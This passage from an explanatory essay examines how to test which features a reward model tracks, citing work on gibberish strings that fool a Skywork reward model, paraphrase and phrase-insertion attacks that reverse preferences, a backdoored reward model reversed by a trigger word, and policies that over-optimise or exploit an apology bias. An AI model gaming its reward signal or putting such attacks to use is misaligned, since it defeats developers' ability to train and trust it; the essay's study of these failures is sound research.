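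A regression fitted on natural images gave predictions for new natural images that correlated above 0.6 with the real responses at 85% of sites. For abstract patterns, only 38% of sites reached that level. A regression fitted on the abstract patterns was better at predicting responses to other abstract patterns but almost useless for natural images.

A surrogate's weights for length and completeness could fail in the same way. One check is to fit the weights on controversial pairs and use them to predict the reward model's margins on ordinary pairs. This can reveal a failure, but passing is only weak evidence that the weights are right, because many wrong combinations would fit ordinary pairs equally well.

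Unusual text doesn't always get unusual scores, however. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for strings that would score highly on a Skywork V2 model, the same one that came first on *RewardBench 2* and last in PMDC. The search had no penalty for leaving natural language, and it found gibberish that scored 43.78 on average, while answers from GPT-5 averaged 17.48 and random tokens averaged −3.42. The model usually gives gibberish a low score, and finding the exceptions took a search guided by the model's own scores. A search that uses only the surrogates' predictions can't target these exceptions, although it may still return odd text.

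### Inputs that a network treats as equivalent

Optimised inputs can also show what a network ignores. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) synthesised model metamers, which are stimuli that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at one stage matched those for, say, a photograph of a cat. The activations at all later stages then matched too, so the network classified the new image as a cat.

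People sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could usually recognise metamers from the early stages of a network. For the latest stages, their accuracy fell almost to chance for all ten standard vision networks tested, while the networks classified these metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Two speech networks gave similar results. Training on repainted photographs, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers more recognisable to people. Adversarial training did, but people still found late-stage metamers harder to recognise than natural images.

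A reward model that computes its score with a linear layer must give the same score to any two texts with the same final internal vector. If a meaningless text had the same vector as a good answer, the model would give both the same score. This would show that the model ignores some differences between the two texts, but it wouldn't show which features determine its scores for ordinary answers.

### Quirks of a single training run

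Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across networks and stages, people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks recognised. Much of the mismatch with human vision therefore seems to come from quirks of individual networks rather than a flaw they all share.

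To test for such quirks in a reward model, a researcher can train several copies on the same data with different random seeds, then score the controversial pairs with each copy. If nearly all the copies prefer the padded answer by a similar margin, the preference probably comes from the data and the training method. If only one copy prefers it, the preference is probably a quirk of that copy.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions, with scores from 1 to 20. The variance of their margins on a given pair averaged 2.37 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning, which correspond to standard deviations of about 1.5 and 0.3 points. A 1-point margin from one of these models is therefore weak evidence about the training method if the pair comes from chat, but much stronger evidence if it comes from reasoning.

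This test can miss quirks that come from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found the largest differences between models with different pretraining seeds, but few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model several times. If researchers change only the later training, the copies will share whatever quirks the original language model had.

A quirk of one copy of a reward model can still matter, because developers usually train a policy against one particular reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the policy becomes highly tuned to that model's preferences. Retraining the reward model shows whether a result applies to others trained in the same way, but not whether the result matters for the one in use.

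### When a small edit reverses a preference

Reward models can also change their preferences after small edits to ordinary text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports two ways to cause this. In one, GPT-4o repeatedly paraphrased both responses, focusing on the words that most affected the score, and stopped when the preference reversed or after 15 rounds. In the other, the researchers added a warning to the preferred response and an endorsement to the rejected one, trying up to five such pairs of phrases. They tested only response pairs that the reward model had originally ranked correctly. For the Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, paraphrasing reversed 41.0% of these preferences on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and the added phrases reversed 36.0%.

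These figures overstate how often ordinary rewording would reverse a preference. Suppose a model prefers one response by 0.8 points, and each paraphrase changes the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. One paraphrase has a 5.5% chance of reversing the preference, but the chance that at least one of 15 independent paraphrases reverses it is 57%. The actual rewrites built on each other and targeted sensitive words, which probably made reversals even easier.

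Many of the original preferences may also have been weak. The Skywork model ranked 61.9% of the pairs correctly before any edits. A model that reliably ranked 24% of pairs correctly and ranked the rest at random would have about the same accuracy, and about 60% of its correct rankings would be due to chance.

The study assumes that people's preferences would stay the same after the edits, which is doubtful for some edits. For example, a warning that a response "may be harmful or misleading" gives readers a reason to trust it less.

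A reversal is evidence of a tracked feature if the edit changes something specific and moves the margin in the same direction on most pairs. Here are some made-up changes in margin:

| Edit to one response | Change on five pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Add an endorsement | +1.1, +0.8, +1.0, +1.2, +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Paraphrase | +1.3, −0.9, +0.2, −1.2, +0.6 | 0.0 |

If the edited response started 1.15 points behind in every pair, each edit would reverse one preference out of five, but only the endorsement has a consistent effect. The paraphrases show that the model is fragile but don't identify a feature that it rewards. A researcher should therefore report the changes in margin for all the edits, including those that didn't reverse a preference.

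*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also used sparse autoencoders to look for a cause inside the models. A classifier using the autoencoder's features distinguished the paraphrased pairs with reversed preferences from unedited pairs with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% with raw activations. It didn't have to distinguish them from paraphrased pairs whose preferences stayed the same, so it may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Its accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases.

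In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether the features caused the reversals. They used a reward model that others had backdoored by poisoning 10% of the training data. Adding one trigger word to the prompt reversed 92.5% of this model's correct preferences. The researchers suppressed the 200 features that each kind of edit had increased most, and compared the result with suppressing 200 random features.

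| Edit | Preferences restored, chosen features | Preferences restored, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Added phrases | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The trigger word clearly acted through the chosen features, and the added phrases partly did. For paraphrases, the chosen features worked no better than random ones. We would expect this if many of these reversals left margins close to zero, where almost any further disturbance could reverse the preference again.

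### What a policy can reach

Failures on unusual text can matter because training a policy also produces unusual text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a policy may come to favour responses that were rare or absent in the preference data. A small average error in the reward can then become large.

The earlier formula for the ideal policy shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's responses contains an apology, and the reward model wrongly adds 0.5 points for it. With a penalty weight β of 0.05, training multiplies the odds of an apology by e^(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000. If nothing else affects the reward, about 96% of the ideal policy's responses contain an apology. The reward model's average error rises from 0.0005 points to 0.48.

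Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of this kind in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Their reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. This is a single case, reported without figures, and the reward model may instead have been rewarding something that often accompanies an apology, such as a refusal. Still, a researcher could have tested for the problem before training the policy by comparing the reward model's scores for a correct answer and an incorrect one that apologised.

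Similar failures are common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that over-optimisation, in which the reward rises while real quality falls, occurs across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, the step that raises the policy's expected reward also makes its responses harder for the reward model to score correctly.

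In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a video generator trained against a fixed reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while the motion score fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and the image quality score fell from 67.91 to 64.23. The generator's videos had become less like those the reward model was trained on. This probably happens faster with video than with text, because the generator could follow the reward model's gradient directly.

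Over-optimisation is a good reason to test unusual responses that a policy might learn to write, but it doesn't justify testing arbitrary strings. The ideal policy makes response y more probable than response y′ only if

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) > β [log π_ref(y′ | x) − log π_ref(y | x)].

The extra reward must outweigh the penalty for writing text that is improbable under the starting model. In the apology example, that penalty is only 0.35 points. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found scored about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. But if a gibberish string has 2,000 tokens with an average log probability of −10, and an ordinary answer has 500 tokens with an average of −1, the gibberish would need to score 975 points more than the answer.

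Removing the penalty removes this limit, but a policy still has to produce a response before it can earn a reward for it. A language model that starts out writing normal prose is unlikely to produce such gibberish by chance. Zhang and colleagues had to transform their language model's output to search beyond natural language.

Even readable failures can be hard for a policy to find. In their simulation, Bukharin and colleagues used two reward models that differed only in the order of their training data. A search for disagreement between them produced a response that fooled the target on 99% of prompts. Ordinary training against the target did so on only 8%, even when continued for three times the best number of steps. The search can therefore find possible failures, but it doesn't show how often a policy would run into them.

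### Questions without a settled answer

Some pairs are hard to interpret because people disagree about them. If 70% of raters prefer the first response, the Bradley-Terry margin that matches their votes is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. So when people judge the pairs, comparing the reward model's margin with the share of votes is better than marking its preference as right or wrong.

An even split can mean that everyone finds the choice difficult, or that two groups hold firm but opposite views. Asking the same people again helps tell these apart, since people with firm views will usually repeat their choice. The reward model doesn't learn this difference in training, because both situations produce the same mix of labels.

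When explanations of a reward model disagree about which of two responses it prefers, the model's scores can still decide between the explanations, whatever people think of the responses. But the result doesn't show that the model's preference is a mistake. To judge whether it is, someone has to say whose preferences the model should represent.

These pairs matter in practice because training can make a policy almost always write a response that only a modest majority prefers. Suppose the reward model correctly gives a margin of 0.85 to a response that 70% of people prefer, and the starting model writes both responses equally often. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy writes the majority's choice about 4,900 times as often as the other.

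A margin between two equally acceptable answers may not reflect any feature the reward model tracks. *RewardBench 2* includes a test of ties, where several answers are right. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports scores on this test of 86.3% for the Skywork model and 15.7% for Beaver-7B, a model trained for safety. With a model like Beaver-7B, a researcher would need many pairs before concluding that it scores one kind of acceptable answer higher than another.

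### Keeping the inputs realistic

Selecting pairs from a pool of real responses keeps them realistic, but it can leave very few useful ones. In the earlier example, length and completeness conflicted in 3,000 pairs. If the researcher also wants formatting and tone to match, and one in ten of those pairs matches on each, only about 30 remain. The pool also can't contain examples of a new habit that a policy develops during training.

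The inequality above suggests where to set the likelihood limit for newly written pairs. If rewards vary by at most 10 points and β is 0.05, the ideal policy won't favour a response that is more than 200 nats less probable than an ordinary one. This limit is generous, and the pairs still need checking, because people rejected many synthetic sentences to which language models had assigned high probability.

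Limits on the inputs can also hide a model's flaws. When Feather and colleagues required their metamers to be smooth, people recognised them more easily. The network hadn't changed, so the smoother images made it look more like human vision than it was.

Responses from a policy trained against the reward model are the most relevant, but they become less varied as training continues. In the video experiment, Su and colleagues found that the spread of generated videos in the reward model's internal features fell from 1.16 to 0.74 times that of real videos. Huang and colleagues report that late in training, reward models often give nearly identical scores to a policy's responses to the same prompt. Pairs of these responses would rarely separate two hypotheses. It helps to sample from several stages of training and to use the surrogates to choose the pairs, because the reward model's scores have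 already shaped the responses.

Results can depend on the style of the model that generates the responses, just as the best model of face perception changed with the face generator. Using several generators guards against this and can also provide more evidence from the same number of pairs. With an error correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier examples, 1,000 pairs from one generator provide only as much evidence as about 10 independent pairs, but 250 from each of four generators provide as much as about 39 if the errors are unrelated between generators. But averaging over the four can hide a flaw that appears with only one, because it shrinks the flaw's effect to a quarter of its size. That flaw may be the most important result if the generator is the model a developer plans to train, so it's worth reporting each generator's results separately.
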